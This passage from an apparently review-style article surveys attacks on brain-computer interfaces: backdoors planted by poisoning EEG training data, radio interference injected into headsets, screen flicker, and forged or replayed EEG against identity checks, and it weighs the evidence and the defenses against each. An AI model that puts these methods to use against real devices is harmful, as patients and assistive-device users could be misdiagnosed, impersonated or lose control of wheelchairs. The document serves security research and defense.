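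Choosing carefully which trials to contaminate helped more where random selection worked poorly. Averaged over four datasets, the best selection method raised the attack's success rate from 68 to 89 percent for a deeper network and from 27 to 62 percent for a shallow one. The advantage shrank as the share of contaminated trials rose toward 10 percent, so careful selection mainly lets an attacker contaminate fewer trials.

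Attacks on an older type of motor imagery decoder succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on both motor imagery datasets. A similar decoder had also resisted best in the 2020 study, but its accuracy there was barely better than guessing, so its resistance meant little. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the older decoder scored 72 and 80 percent on clean data, which makes its resistance more convincing. Contaminating the training data still lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 80 percent to between 66 and 73 percent, depending on which of the six selection methods was used.

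The attack was also much weaker when the training recordings and the new user's task involved partly different movements. Even with 20 percent of the trials contaminated, it succeeded against EEGNet only 20 to 29 percent of the time.

### Filters and correct labels

In the attacks described so far, the attacker adds a pattern to the signal and gives the contaminated trials a chosen label, which is often wrong. Later studies changed one of these two steps.

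*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) used a filter as the backdoor trigger. Bagley and colleagues describe a backdoor of this type that uses a spatial filter, which recombines the signals from different electrodes. The attacker applies the filter to a small share of the training trials, and the decoder later gives the output the attacker chose whenever the same filter is applied to a user's EEG. The 2024 study found its attacks effective on three datasets from different kinds of BCI task.

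Many EEG decoders use spatial filters as a normal processing step, so a malicious one could be hard to recognize. But to use it, the attacker has to change how the user's system processes signals, which takes much more access than publishing a dataset.

In *Professor X*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor without mislabeling any trial, so simply looking for recordings that don't match their labels won't reveal it. Bagley and colleagues report that inspecting the signal's frequencies can also miss this kind of contamination.

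### How realistic the access is

Meng and colleagues describe two ways to contaminate training data. An insider who helps collect or process recordings, or build the decoder, could do it directly. Anyone else could publish a contaminated dataset and wait for people to use it. Many sites ask users to register before downloading, so the attacker would learn who had downloaded the data.

An attacker can easily publish a poisoned dataset, but one from an unknown source might attract little interest, because the recordings researchers use most come from competitions and established laboratories. Even if a developer used it, the attacker would also have to find a person using the resulting decoder and get the trigger into that person's EEG. An attacker who could do this by altering the data stream could often overwrite the output instead, as in the speller attacks. A backdoor is easier to hide,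 though, and requires no knowledge of the user's brain signals.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker contaminating a real EEG dataset. The researchers in these studies contaminated their own copies of public recordings. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since Bagley and colleagues warn that contaminated stored records could be used in training for months or years before anyone noticed.

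### Provenance, screening and retraining

Developers can try to keep contaminated data out of training or to remove a backdoor afterward. For the first approach, Bagley and colleagues recommend recording where each dataset came from, using cryptography to verify that it has not changed, limiting who can alter it and auditing it before training. They give no test results for these measures on EEG. A cryptographic check can detect changes made to a dataset after publication, but not contamination the publisher introduced beforehand. In that case, provenance records would show which decoders used the data, so that developers could retrain them.

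Methods for screening the recordings themselves are less developed. Jiang and colleagues mention that averaging many contaminated trials might reveal a fixed trigger, which is one reason for an attacker to use few of them, but they did not test averaging as a defense. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a backdoor defense for forecasting models, notes that defenses for time series in general remain largely unexplored.

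Retraining has the clearest results. When Meng and colleagues retrained contaminated decoders on a tenth of the test trials, accuracy rose and attack success fell, but the backdoor remained. Jiang and colleagues retrained the whole network on 20 percent of the new user's trials, all of them clean. The table shows attack success rates for EEGNet before and after retraining. "Chosen trials" refers to the method that reached 94.3 percent.

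| Task | Random trials, before | Random trials, after | Chosen trials, before | Chosen trials, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 83% | 11% | 94% | 21% |
| Error response | 78% | 61% | 93% | 75% |
| Motor imagery, nine people | 97% | 73% | 99% | 91% |
| Motor imagery, seven people | 73% | 46% | 83% | 80% |

Retraining removed most of the P300 backdoor but left the motor imagery backdoors largely intact when the attacker had chosen the trials. Jiang and colleagues suggest that retraining masks faint triggers more easily. The amount of clean data may also matter, because 20 percent of a P300 user's recordings was about 660 trials, compared with 29 for a user in the nine-person motor imagery dataset. Collecting more clean trials would lengthen the calibration that transfer learning is meant to shorten. Retraining is also safe only if the new data are clean, which is harder to ensure for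 decoders that keep learning during use.

Other defenses had mixed results. Meng and colleagues randomly switched off 10 percent of the activity in each layer of the network, which made the attack less successful but slightly reduced accuracy. Jiang and colleagues added slightly altered copies of the recordings to the training data, a common way to make decoders more robust, but found no significant protection overall.

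*Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, presents a defense designed specifically for EEG. The defense estimates how much different parts of a network contribute to the backdoor, removes the connections that appear most responsible and retrains the network. On three competition datasets, it reduced attack success more than other pruning methods while keeping accuracy high. But it identifies the connections to remove by measuring how often the attack succeeds, which requires examples containing the trigger, and a hospital with no reason to suspect a backdoor would not have any.

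## False brain signals introduced through the sensor or the screen

The attacks on spellers and the backdoors all changed EEG recordings that were already digital. To do this to someone using a decoder, an attacker would normally need access to the data stream. Two studies from 2023 did not need that access because they sent radio signals to the EEG equipment, which recorded them as if they were brain activity. This is out-of-band signal injection, since EEG electrodes are meant to pick up voltages on the scalp, not radio waves. A small study from 2022 instead changed what people saw on the screen.

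### Why EEG equipment picks up radio waves

Any wire can act as an antenna. A passing radio wave pushes charge back and forth in it, which produces a small voltage. A stray 50 microvolts is an error of 0.005 percent in a one-volt signal, but it can be as large as the brain signal in an EEG recording, and the amplifier enlarges both.

But radio waves oscillate far too fast to resemble EEG. A perfect amplifier would reproduce their positive and negative swings equally, and a filter would then remove them. Real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, so their output includes a small part that depends on the square of the input voltage v:

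output = a·v + b·v²

Here a is the ordinary amplification and b is small. As v swings between positive and negative, the first part averages to zero, but the second part does not because a square is never negative. Its average grows with the strength of the wave, so if that strength slowly rises and falls, a matching slow signal appears in the recording. Filters designed to keep EEG will also keep this signal if it changes at a similar rate.

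The conversion is imperfect. In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) found that the signal they recorded contained components that were not in the signal they sent.

### Control of a speller, a drone and a meditation program

In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) attacked three kinds of EEG device (research, open-source and consumer). They also took control of three applications, making a speller type any character they wanted, crashing a drone, and making a meditation program report a false meditative state. They needed no access to the software or the data. Bagley and colleagues report that the attack had a range of about three meters and worked through walls.

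According to Bagley and colleagues, a strong enough false signal can completely override the genuine one. The perturbations used against spellers, by contrast, were small changes calculated for a particular decoder. An attacker who can override the brain signal has less need for such precision, but leaves a recording that looks less like the user's own.

The study is the best evidence so far that an attacker could deliver a false signal to a working EEG system. It tested real equipment and complete applications, so it is at least a bench test. Neither its abstract nor the account by Bagley and colleagues specifies whether a person or a stand-in wore the electrodes, and the abstract gives no success rates. If no person wore them, the false signal did not have to compete with real brain activity, and nobody could have reacted when the speller typed the wrong letter.

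Armengol-Urpi and colleagues also warn that injected signals could lead to serious misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests. The other 2023 study looked at a medical task of this kind.

### Interference from a watermelon

Hossen and colleagues placed electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity like a scalp, and sent radio signals from about one meter away. They recorded the interference, scaled it to a range comparable to that of stored EEG recordings, and added it to those recordings in software. The recordings consisted of 500 segments of 23.6 seconds each, 100 of which contained seizures. The researchers trained six seizure detectors on 375 segments and tested them on the other 125. They assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detectors.

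With one type of interference, a neural network labeled all 125 test segments as seizures. Only 25 were, so its accuracy fell from 99.2 to 20 percent. Labeling every segment "no seizure" would have given 80 percent accuracy.

The study's other scores confirm this reading. Precision is the share of a detector's answers for a class that are correct. For "seizure" it was 25/125, or 0.2. The network never answered "no seizure", so that class added nothing to the overall precision. Hossen and colleagues weighted each class by its share of the recordings, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the figure they published.

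The network therefore still caught every seizure, but it also raised a false alarm on every normal recording. A likely reason is that seizures are periods of excessive electrical activity, and interference makes a recording look more active. False alarms could lead to unnecessary treatment, but a missed seizure can be more dangerous. Hossen and colleagues leave for future work whether an attacker could deliberately hide seizures, though some of their tests did so by accident. The scores for logistic regression, one of the simpler detectors, imply that it missed none of the 25 seizures on clean data but five under one type of interference.

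The results varied widely with the detector and the interference. The table shows accuracy for three of the ten types they tested.

| Detector | Clean data | Noise in one brain-wave band | Noise in another brain-wave band | A simple repeating wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99% | 67% | 20% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 99% | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| Decision tree | 98% | 62% | 93% | 92% |
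| Random forest | 99% | 20% | 92% | 95% |
| Nearest neighbors | 97% | 27% | 96% | 94% |
| Neural network | 99% | 20% | 86% | 99% |

The network's 20 percent was its worst result, and in two of the ten tests its accuracy stayed at 99.2 percent. Hossen and colleagues say their method can evade a wide range of detectors without knowledge of any of them. The results for the first type of noise in the table support this, since all six detectors lost at least 32 percentage points. But the second type hardly affected three of them, so an attacker who knew nothing about the detector could easily choose a signal that did little.

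### Why this is weaker evidence than a live attack

The watermelon experiment tested whether interference could enter the equipment, but its effect on the detectors was simulated by adding the recorded interference to stored EEG in software. This assumes that a real device would also simply add the two signals. Strong interference can push an amplifier beyond its working range, where it distorts or loses the genuine signal. The stored EEG also came from a public dataset, not from the equipment that picked up the interference.

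Another limitation is that Hossen and colleagues scaled the interference after the recording, to a range comparable with the EEG itself. The results show what interference of that strength would do to the detectors, but not whether a transmitter at the same distance could produce it in a patient's EEG. By comparison, the perturbations in the main P300 speller test had less than a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

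Live measurements come from *E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026), which used radio noise for a different purpose, to protect privacy. The noise was meant to make it harder for anyone with access to pooled EEG from a classroom or factory to learn about one person. In one comparison, a headset recorded an average of 53 microvolts of noise on a dummy head and 29 on a person. Kalupahana and colleagues attribute the difference to the wires connecting the dummy to an EEG simulator. The watermelon had no simulator, so the same ratio may not apply to it, but the comparison shows how much readings from a stand-in can differ from those on a human head.

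The noise also varied more on the person, who moved slightly during the test. When four people wore headsets at once, the one near walls and a screen was exposed less effectively than planned. It is therefore easier to reach one headset in a clear line than every headset in a room.

Ten volunteers then used a four-choice SSVEP interface. Radio signals raised the average noise in their recordings from 21.5 to 28.8 microvolts, and the decoder's accuracy on their pooled data fell from 72.5 to 69.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers added random noise and cleaned the data before decoding, so this small loss does not show that the decoder would withstand an attack. They had also switched off the headset's filter for power-line hum, so the noise level may differ from that in ordinary use.

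### Perturbations that obey the physics of the scalp

A signal that reaches the scalp spreads to several electrodes, so a perturbation that depends on a precise difference between neighboring channels may be impossible to produce from outside. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) tested how much protection this gives by modeling how signals travel across the scalp and searching for perturbations that would look natural and fit this spread.

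The target was a version of EEGNet, the compact network from the first EEG attacks, built into a wearable device. The attack still succeeded more than half the time despite the physical limits on the perturbation. However, the perturbation's spread was modeled mathematically, so the result shows that such perturbations exist, not that anyone has delivered one to a person's scalp.

### Flicker on the screen

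In *Adversarial Stimuli*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) ran a live test in which the electrodes recorded genuine brain activity throughout. Seven people aged 23 to 31 played Pong by motor imagery. They imagined throwing a ball to move the paddle up and kicking one to move it down. In the attack condition, the paddle and ball flickered at random intervals.

The participants first did a warm-up in which the ball stayed still and they could earn up to 12 points by moving the paddle as instructed. They then played a full game against the computer, scoring a point each time they hit the ball.

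| Task | Average score, normal | Average score, with flicker | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 6.3 | 3.7 | 41% |
| Full game | 17.1 | 8.0 | 53% |

All seven people scored lower with flicker in both tasks. (The article gives the average warm-up score with flicker as 3.17, but the individual scores average 3.71.) For the two tasks together, the researchers report p = 0.0003, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if flicker had no effect. That test counts each person twice, as if the two tasks had involved different people. Testing each task separately also gave low p-values, 0.0001 for the warm-up and 0.0013 for the full game.

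These are game scores, not the share of imagined movements that the decoder classified correctly. A flickering ball may be harder to follow, which would lower a player's score in the full game even with a perfect decoder. This cannot easily explain the warm-up results, because the ball did not move in the warm-up. The article does not give the order in which people played the normal and flickering versions, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the scores.

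Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that the attack does more damage under time pressure, but their data support this less clearly. They divided each person's loss in the full game by that person's normal score, but divided the loss in the warm-up by the maximum of 12 points, which made the warm-up losses look smaller. Dividing both by the normal score gives average individual losses of 41 percent in the warm-up and 51 percent in the full game. The test statistic for this difference is 1.90, just short of the 1.94 the study required for significance.

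It is unclear why the flicker lowered the scores. The EEG did not contain the rhythm that a flickering object normally produces. The rhythms that motor imagery decoders rely on were weaker, which might have made the imagined movements harder to detect. The researchers considered divided attention as an explanation but did not find enough evidence for it in the recordings. They leave open whether the vulnerability lies in the equipment and software or in human attention.

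The attack made people perform worse but did not let the attacker choose their movements. It also required the attacker to control the game's display. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that flickering room lights could have a similar effect without access to the computer, but they did not test this.

### What the defenses cost

Shielding puts conductive material around the electrodes, wires or circuits to weaken radio waves before they become part of the recording. Hossen and colleagues warn that it makes a headset heavier, which matters if people wear it all day. The protection is also incomplete, since deliberate interference has affected other kinds of shielded sensors. A shielded room adds no weight to the headset, but it protects users only while they are inside and may still let some interference through.

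Removing exposed wires gives uneven protection. When Kalupahana and colleagues tested a headset without exposed wires on one participant, an electrode recorded more than 70 microvolts of noise. Two other headsets recorded about 16 and 10 microvolts at their most affected electrodes.

Kalupahana and colleagues report that earlier attack papers also proposed active electrodes, which amplify the signal at the scalp. Interference that enters further along the wire is then small compared with the amplified EEG. But each electrode needs its own electronics, and the amplifier still boosts any interference that enters before it.

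Another proposal, common-mode rejection, subtracts the signal common to all channels. It works best when interference reaches every electrode equally. Wires of different lengths can pick up different amounts of interference, which leaves some of the false signal behind. The subtraction can also remove brain activity that several electrodes share.

For other types of sensor, researchers have developed methods that detect electromagnetic interference or try to recover the original reading. Hossen and colleagues caution that anyone adapting these methods to EEG must check that they do not disturb normal use, because EEG equipment is much more sensitive. EEG is also noisier and less predictable than a heartbeat or recorded speech, so there is no clear normal signal to compare a reading with. This makes it hard to build a detector that catches attacks without also rejecting genuine brain activity.

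Filtering works well against a simple wave, which appears as a sharp peak when software separates a recording into frequencies. Cutting a narrow range of frequencies around the peak removes little of the EEG. Noise spread across a brain-wave band is harder to remove because it overlaps with the activity the decoder needs. Hossen and colleagues passed all the contaminated recordings through a standard EEG filter before testing the detectors, and the neural network still fell to 20 percent.

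Protecting the connection between headset and computer does not stop false signals introduced through the sensor or the screen. *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface* (Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto, 2021) describes a method that mixes several EEG channels at the headset in a secret, changing pattern and checks at the computer that they still match. The method caught 99.996 percent of simulated attacks that replaced data on the way to the computer. Interference picked up by the electrodes would be mixed in the same way as the brain signal, so the channels would still match.

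Shielding and interference detection would not help against a flickering screen, because the recorded EEG is genuine. Upadhayay and Behzadan ask whether training the decoder and its user with such flicker would make them more resistant, but they have not yet tested this.

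## Forged and replayed EEG in identity checks and consumer headsets

Some researchers want to use EEG as a password. The decoder would then output whether a recording comes from the authorized user, rather than a letter or a movement. *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026) lists device unlocking, access control and continuous identity checks as possible uses. An attacker only needs to give such a system data that it accepts, and doesn't have to produce the signal with their own brain. Part of EEG's appeal had been that it seemed impossible to copy. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Non-Invasive Brain Signals* (2019) contrasted it with fingerprints and voices, which people can fake, and called it "virtually impossible for an imposter to mimic".

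### Templates, thresholds and two kinds of error

To enroll a person, the system records their EEG several times and condenses the recordings into a template. In the systems that Tapal and Bagley (2026) tested in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, the template describes how the signals at each pair of electrodes vary together. With 32 electrodes, that makes 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 numbers, counting each electrode's pairing with itself. At login, the system calculates the same numbers from a new recording q and compares them with the template μ of the person the user claims to be. The simplest method accepts the recording if the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

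similarity(q, μ) ≥ τ

An identity check can falsely accept the wrong person or falsely reject the right one. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, and guessing would give 50 percent.

Most studies measure false acceptance with impostors who submit their own EEG. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) justifies this by arguing that nobody can observe another person's EEG from outside, the way they could watch someone type a password. *NeuroShield* (2026), which presents a model for recognizing people across different headsets, uses the same test as a baseline. This test measures how often two people's brain signals are too alike to tell apart, but not how often a forgery is accepted.

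### Altered recordings in three conditions

Tapal and Bagley simulated an attacker that started with an EEG recording from someone other than the victim and submitted altered versions of it. This is a weaker starting point than the victim's own EEG. The attacker learned only whether the system accepted each version, and did not know the template or the threshold.

Tapal and Bagley used six public datasets, with 15 or 20 people from each. In two, people watched a rapid series of faces or letters and looked for rare targets. In two others, they rested with their eyes open for one part and closed for the other. In the last two, they imagined moving a hand. Tapal and Bagley set the threshold to reject about one in ten genuine recordings, then compared three ways of deciding whether a recording matched. The table shows how often each method accepted an impostor.

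| Recording condition | Similarity to template, unaltered | Similarity to template, altered | Naive Bayes, altered | Support vector machine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching faces | 10% | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Watching letters | 11% | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Resting (four tests) | 81–90% | 76–86% | 58–81% | 74–84% |
| Imagined movement, first dataset | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagined movement, second dataset | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

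The system accepted more than 80 percent of other people's unaltered resting EEG recordings. Altering them made acceptance slightly less likely, so the attack does not explain the high rate. Changing the threshold would not fix the problem, because the equal error rates were 35 to 49 percent. The adaptive attack raised acceptance by only 3 to 5 percentage points when people watched faces or letters, and not at all when they imagined movements.

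The zeros for naive Bayes, which treats each of the 528 numbers separately, are less impressive than they look, because a method that rejects most genuine recordings will also reject impostors. It rejected 79 percent of genuine recordings when people watched faces and 52 percent when they watched letters, far more than the intended 10 percent.

The support vector machine, which learns a boundary between each person and everyone else, resisted the attack in the table but not two others that used neural networks to design the alterations. One of these also used some of the enrollment data. The two attacks succeeded 19 to 20 percent of the time on faces and letters, but results varied so much between people that the pattern was close to an attack always working on one person in five and never on the rest. The alterations were also large, at 32 to 48 percent of the signal's magnitude, compared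 with 5 to 9 percent in the main P300 speller test. On imagined movements, the best success rate for any attack was 11 percent, and six of the 20 people accounted for most of the successes.

The attacker had 1,000 tries in each recording session. An ordinary limit on failed logins would remove most of the feedback the attacker learned from, but a 10 percent false acceptance rate would still be unsafe. With five independent tries at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

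### Resting EEG and the length of the recording

Tapal and Bagley recommend against using resting EEG for authentication under any threat model. They support this with a further test using attack recordings from a different task and from people the system had never enrolled. Systems based on resting EEG accepted 46 percent of these recordings on average, while those based on imagined movement accepted none. The recordings had to match the system's electrode layout and signal strength. Acceptance ranged from 56 to 74 percent for one set of resting recordings and from 9 to 17 percent for another.

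The evidence is strong for the systems Tapal and Bagley tested, but a claim about "any threat model" is broader than one about "any system". Each resting recording lasted only 0.65 seconds, while each recording of imagined movement lasted four. A longer sample could give a more stable picture of a person's resting EEG, and Tapal and Bagley name longer recordings as a possible improvement. Length cannot fully explain the weaker resting results, since recordings of people watching faces and letters were also 0.65 seconds long and worked much better. Still, the study does not separate the effect of resting from that of a very short sample. *BrainPhone* (2026) cites much better results for other EEG authentication systems, with accuracies of 97 to 98 percent.

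Imagined movement also looks less suitable when the user returns on another day. When Tapal and Bagley enrolled people in one session and tested them in a later one, the equal error rate for imagined movement rose from 8 to 35 percent. The system still accepted only about 5 percent of altered recordings, which suggests it failed mainly by rejecting its own users. The equal error rate for faces rose from 15 percent to 31–34 percent, with little difference between a gap of a week and one of several months.

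### Replay and fresh challenges

In a replay attack, the attacker submits a recording of the victim's own EEG. The recording should match the template without any alteration, so a better matching method offers little protection. Tapal and Bagley describe this threat but do not test it.

One proposed defense against replayed EEG is a challenge that changes with every login. The system would show a new sequence of images and check that the user's P300 responses occur at the right times. An old recording would contain responses timed to an earlier sequence. Timing needs a separate check because the template describes relations between electrodes and doesn't include when responses occur.

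The proposal has not been tested in practice. It requires a template made with some images to recognize the same person when they see others. Tapal and Bagley cite the nearly identical error rates for faces and letters as evidence that it would. But the two experiments used different people, and each system was enrolled and tested on only one kind of image. The results show that either kind can distinguish people, but not that a single template works for both. A fresh challenge would also fail if the attacker could capture the victim's live response or generate a convincing one, though Tapal and Bagley consider generating one an unsolved problem.

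### Why a stolen recording is hard to replace

*TopoCryptoEEG* calls EEG "non-renewable" because the patterns that identify a person come from their body and, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak. Bagley and colleagues add that these patterns persist across tasks and mental states, so removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous. A company that collects EEG to control a game therefore also holds biometric data, even if it never intended to identify anyone.

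Enrolling again with a different task might help, since systems based on imagined movement rejected every recording from another task. But those recordings came from other people, so the test did not show whether someone's stolen resting EEG could unlock their own account after such a switch.

Attackers can steal EEG recordings from many places. *BrainPhone* describes a malicious game or wellness app that asks for ordinary Bluetooth permission and records raw EEG whenever the headset is active. Tom's Hardware reports in *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* that sleep trackers have gathered tens of millions of hours of EEG.

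*TopoCryptoEEG* proposes keeping EEG encrypted throughout the identity check, including during calculations. This could reduce leaks, but it does not show whether the submitted signal was genuine. The encryption must also stay secure for longer than it would for a password. Bagley and colleagues warn that attackers can store encrypted recordings until quantum computers can break the encryption, and they recommend methods designed to resist quantum attacks. They also advise companies to consider future decoders when deciding how long to keep data, because those decoders may extract more from recordings that reveal little today.

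### More than 300 vulnerabilities in consumer headsets

An identity check is one program in a larger system. In *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), Tarkhani, Qendro and their Cambridge-led team examined the hardware, software and network connections of headsets from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI. They found more than 300 vulnerabilities across six routes of attack. The possible consequences ranged from leaked brain recordings to remote control of devices operated by the headset.

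These flaws are in products people can buy, so they belong to the fourth of the five grades of evidence. The total is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how serious the average flaw is, and one flaw that gives an attacker control matters more than dozens that crash an app. The total also covers products as they were in 2022, and some may have changed since.

As a defense, the team built Argus, which tracks sensitive data as they move between programs and blocks transfers that break the rules. This approach, known as information flow control, is meant to stop an app with permission to read EEG from passing the data on to someone else, which encryption does not prevent. Argus increased memory use and running time by less than 15 percent.

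### The five NERVE attacks

Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in *NERVE Attacks* (2026), by Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues. They group attacks on brain-computer interfaces into five kinds, whose initials give the name:

- **Neuro-mimetic forgery** produces an artificial brain signal that the decoder accepts, without any recording of the user.
- **Evasion via desynchronization** shifts the timing of a genuine signal so that the decoder misses the useful part.
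- **Replay-based hijacking** sends a recorded signal again to repeat a command.
- **Vein tapping** exploits unencrypted radio links, missing authentication, exposed model files and unsafe software.
- **Embedded backdoors** are hidden in a model and respond to a trigger.

The team also built EEGle, an AI-assisted framework for testing the security of these systems, and used it to find 17 new attack instances. In *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026), co-author Anil Madhavapeddy describes a demonstration on the BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024, a competition for people who use assistive technology. The game's three tasks were moving a cursor, steering a wheelchair and operating an ice machine with a robotic arm, and replayed, altered and artificial signals took over all three in about eight seconds.

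In the ice machine task, a wrong output tipped the robotic arm over. That does no harm in a game, but Madhavapeddy points out that real wheelchairs and prosthetics are meant to use the same mechanisms. The false signals produced complete actions, so the demonstration is stronger evidence than an accuracy figure for a decoder alone. It does not show how a person in a real wheelchair would respond, or whether the chair's safety controls would stop a false action.

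The backdoor triggers resemble an eye blink, a muscle twitch or interference from the power supply, all of which occur in ordinary EEG. The abstract reports a "stealth-effectiveness spectrum" unique to BCI backdoors, but gives no success rates. Such a trade-off is plausible because a trigger that looks like a blink attracts little suspicion, but the model may confuse it with real blinks and respond at the wrong time. A trigger can also be too faint to work, like the weakest one that Meng and colleagues tried.

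### Whether generative AI lowers the skill required

*NERVE Attacks* also concludes that generative AI makes attacks easier for non-experts. Madhavapeddy says language models can supply the physiological values needed to forge a motor imagery signal, so the attacker needs no training in neuroscience.

This is good evidence that models can replace one kind of expertise. Measuring how much they help would require comparing novices working with and without a model, but no such comparison appears in the abstract or Madhavapeddy's account. The test would also need to separate the model's contribution from EEGle's, since a ready-made framework also lowers the skill required. Attackers still need access to a headset's radio link, software or sensor, which knowledge of the brain does not provide. Madhavapeddy notes that the same models can also search for flaws, which could help both manufacturers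 and attackers.

### Flaws in the link and flaws in the decoder

Many of these weaknesses are common to wireless devices and have familiar remedies. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, recommend encrypting data sent to and from the brain, requiring authorization for software changes and limiting network connections. Bagley and colleagues suggest giving each device a digital credential at the factory so that a computer can check that it is connected to a genuine headset. The table shows how such measures apply to the five kinds of attack.

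| Attack | Main weakness | Measure that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vein tapping | Radio link and software | Encryption, authentication and software repairs | Undiscovered flaws and malicious apps with permission to read EEG |
| Replay | Radio link | Authentication with a freshness check | Old signals that enter through the sensor |
| Forgery | Decoder | Authentication, if the forgery arrives by radio | False signals that enter through the sensor |
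| Desynchronization | Decoder | No published defense, according to Madhavapeddy | Timing changes that the decoder cannot handle |
| Backdoor | Model | A signature showing that nobody has replaced the model | A backdoor that was present before signing |

Encryption alone does not prevent replay, because an attacker can resend an encrypted message without decrypting it. The receiver must also be able to recognize a repeated message, for example from a counter that the attacker cannot change. This check would not detect an old recording fed into a genuine headset, because the headset would send it in new, correctly authenticated messages. The changing challenge that Tapal and Bagley proposed for identity checks is meant to prevent this kind of replay. Authentication would also let through the radio signals that Armengol-Urpi and colleagues injected at the sensor.

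Madhavapeddy acknowledges a similar limit in Argus, the team's 2022 defense, which covers "only the systems half of the problem". Argus can stop an app from leaking EEG or reaching a device it should not control, but cannot correct a decoder that gives the wrong output for data from a permitted source.

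## Intracortical decoders: what has and has not been demonstrated

Every decoder attack described so far used EEG. There appears to be no published attack on an intracortical decoder. Searches of preprint and medical databases turn up no adversarial test on recorded spikes, even the simplest kind, in which researchers alter stored recordings in software, and no live attack on an animal or person using such a decoder. A company could have run such a test without publishing it.

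The BCI attacks that Wu and colleagues reviewed in 2021 involved EEG, as did the decoder attacks that Bagley and colleagues cited in July 2026 as already demonstrated. Nobody seems to have tried to attack an intracortical decoder, so the lack of reported attacks is not much evidence that these decoders are secure. A first test would not require surgery, since researchers already share intracortical recordings to compare decoders. *SPINT* (2025), which presents a decoder for arm and hand movement, cites one such benchmark, FALCON (2024).

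The closest published work consists of simulated attacks on neurons and tests of how intracortical decoders cope with natural changes in the signal.

### Similar terms for different systems

Attacks on spiking neural networks can be mistaken for attacks on recorded spikes. These networks are computer programs whose units exchange brief pulses, loosely modeled on neurons. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its attack made three such networks misclassify every test sample they had previously classified correctly, with an average perturbation of at most 0.0585 percent. This is a reason to doubt that pulse-like input protects a decoder, but the study did not attack decoders of brain activity.

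*FlyHack* (2026) attacked a simulation of a fly's visual system by altering a movie of a moving pattern until the direction decoded from the simulation was more than 90 degrees wrong. The alteration needed about half the strength of a simple pattern moving the opposite way. The attack changed the simulation's visual input and involved no recorded spikes.

The word "adversarial" can also refer to a training method that involves no attacker. *ALIGN* (2026) uses this method to make a speech decoder learn features that stay the same from one recording session to the next.

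### Simulated attacks on neurons

The simulated attacks concern implants that stimulate the brain, not decoders that read its activity. In *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling*, López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2020) trained a small artificial neural network to guide a mouse out of a maze, then rebuilt the network's 276 units as model neurons in a brain simulator. A flooding attack stimulated many of these neurons at once, and a scanning attack stimulated them one after another.

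Both attacks reduced the number of spikes and shifted their timing. Scanning reduced the number more, while flooding acted faster. However, the simulated mouse moved along a fixed path whatever its neurons did, so the experiment could not show whether the altered spikes would have led it the wrong way.

A follow-up, *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack over Invasive BCI* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and Martínez Pérez, 2021), addressed this question indirectly. It added an attack that silences neurons and applied it to the model neurons and, separately, to the artificial network that chose the mouse's moves. Attacking more positions in the maze reduced the number of spikes the neurons produced and increased the number of steps the mouse needed to get out. The evidence linking lost spikes to bad decisions is therefore a correlation between the results of two simulations, which was about 0.8 for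 flooding and weaker for silencing.

The 2020 article states that its network cannot be compared with a real brain and that finding vulnerabilities in actual devices was not its aim. *Neural cyberattacks applied to the vision under realistic visual stimuli* (2025) repeated flooding and silencing on a much more detailed model of about 230,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, which was shown flashes, a movie and moving stripes. The anatomy is more realistic, but the model is still a simulation. These attacks used model neurons, so they do not meet even the lowest of the five grades of evidence, which requires stored recordings.

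Evidence about attacks on patients through stimulation is similarly lacking. In 2018, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* called an attack on a deep brain stimulator "currently hypothetical". The paper distinguishes blind attacks, such as switching the device off, from targeted ones that require knowledge of the patient. Researchers have also studied the radio link of a real neurostimulator, but a flaw in that link would not show that a decoder can be fooled.

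### How the differences from EEG might matter

Intracortical decoders differ from EEG decoders in at least four ways that could affect an attack. The following points are arguments rather than evidence, because nobody appears to have tested any of these differences against an attacker.

Intracortical electrodes are under the skull, which makes them harder to reach than those in a headset. But a user who suspects a problem cannot remove an implant as easily as a headset. Schroder and colleagues note that a disabled implant may require surgery.

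Intracortical decoders also differ in their input, which is commonly spike counts, the number of times the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold (Sussillo, Stavisky and colleagues, 2016, *Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability*). Interference too weak to cause or prevent a crossing leaves the count unchanged, which should block many small perturbations. Stronger interference could still add false spikes, and the counts omit the pulse shapes that might reveal them as false.

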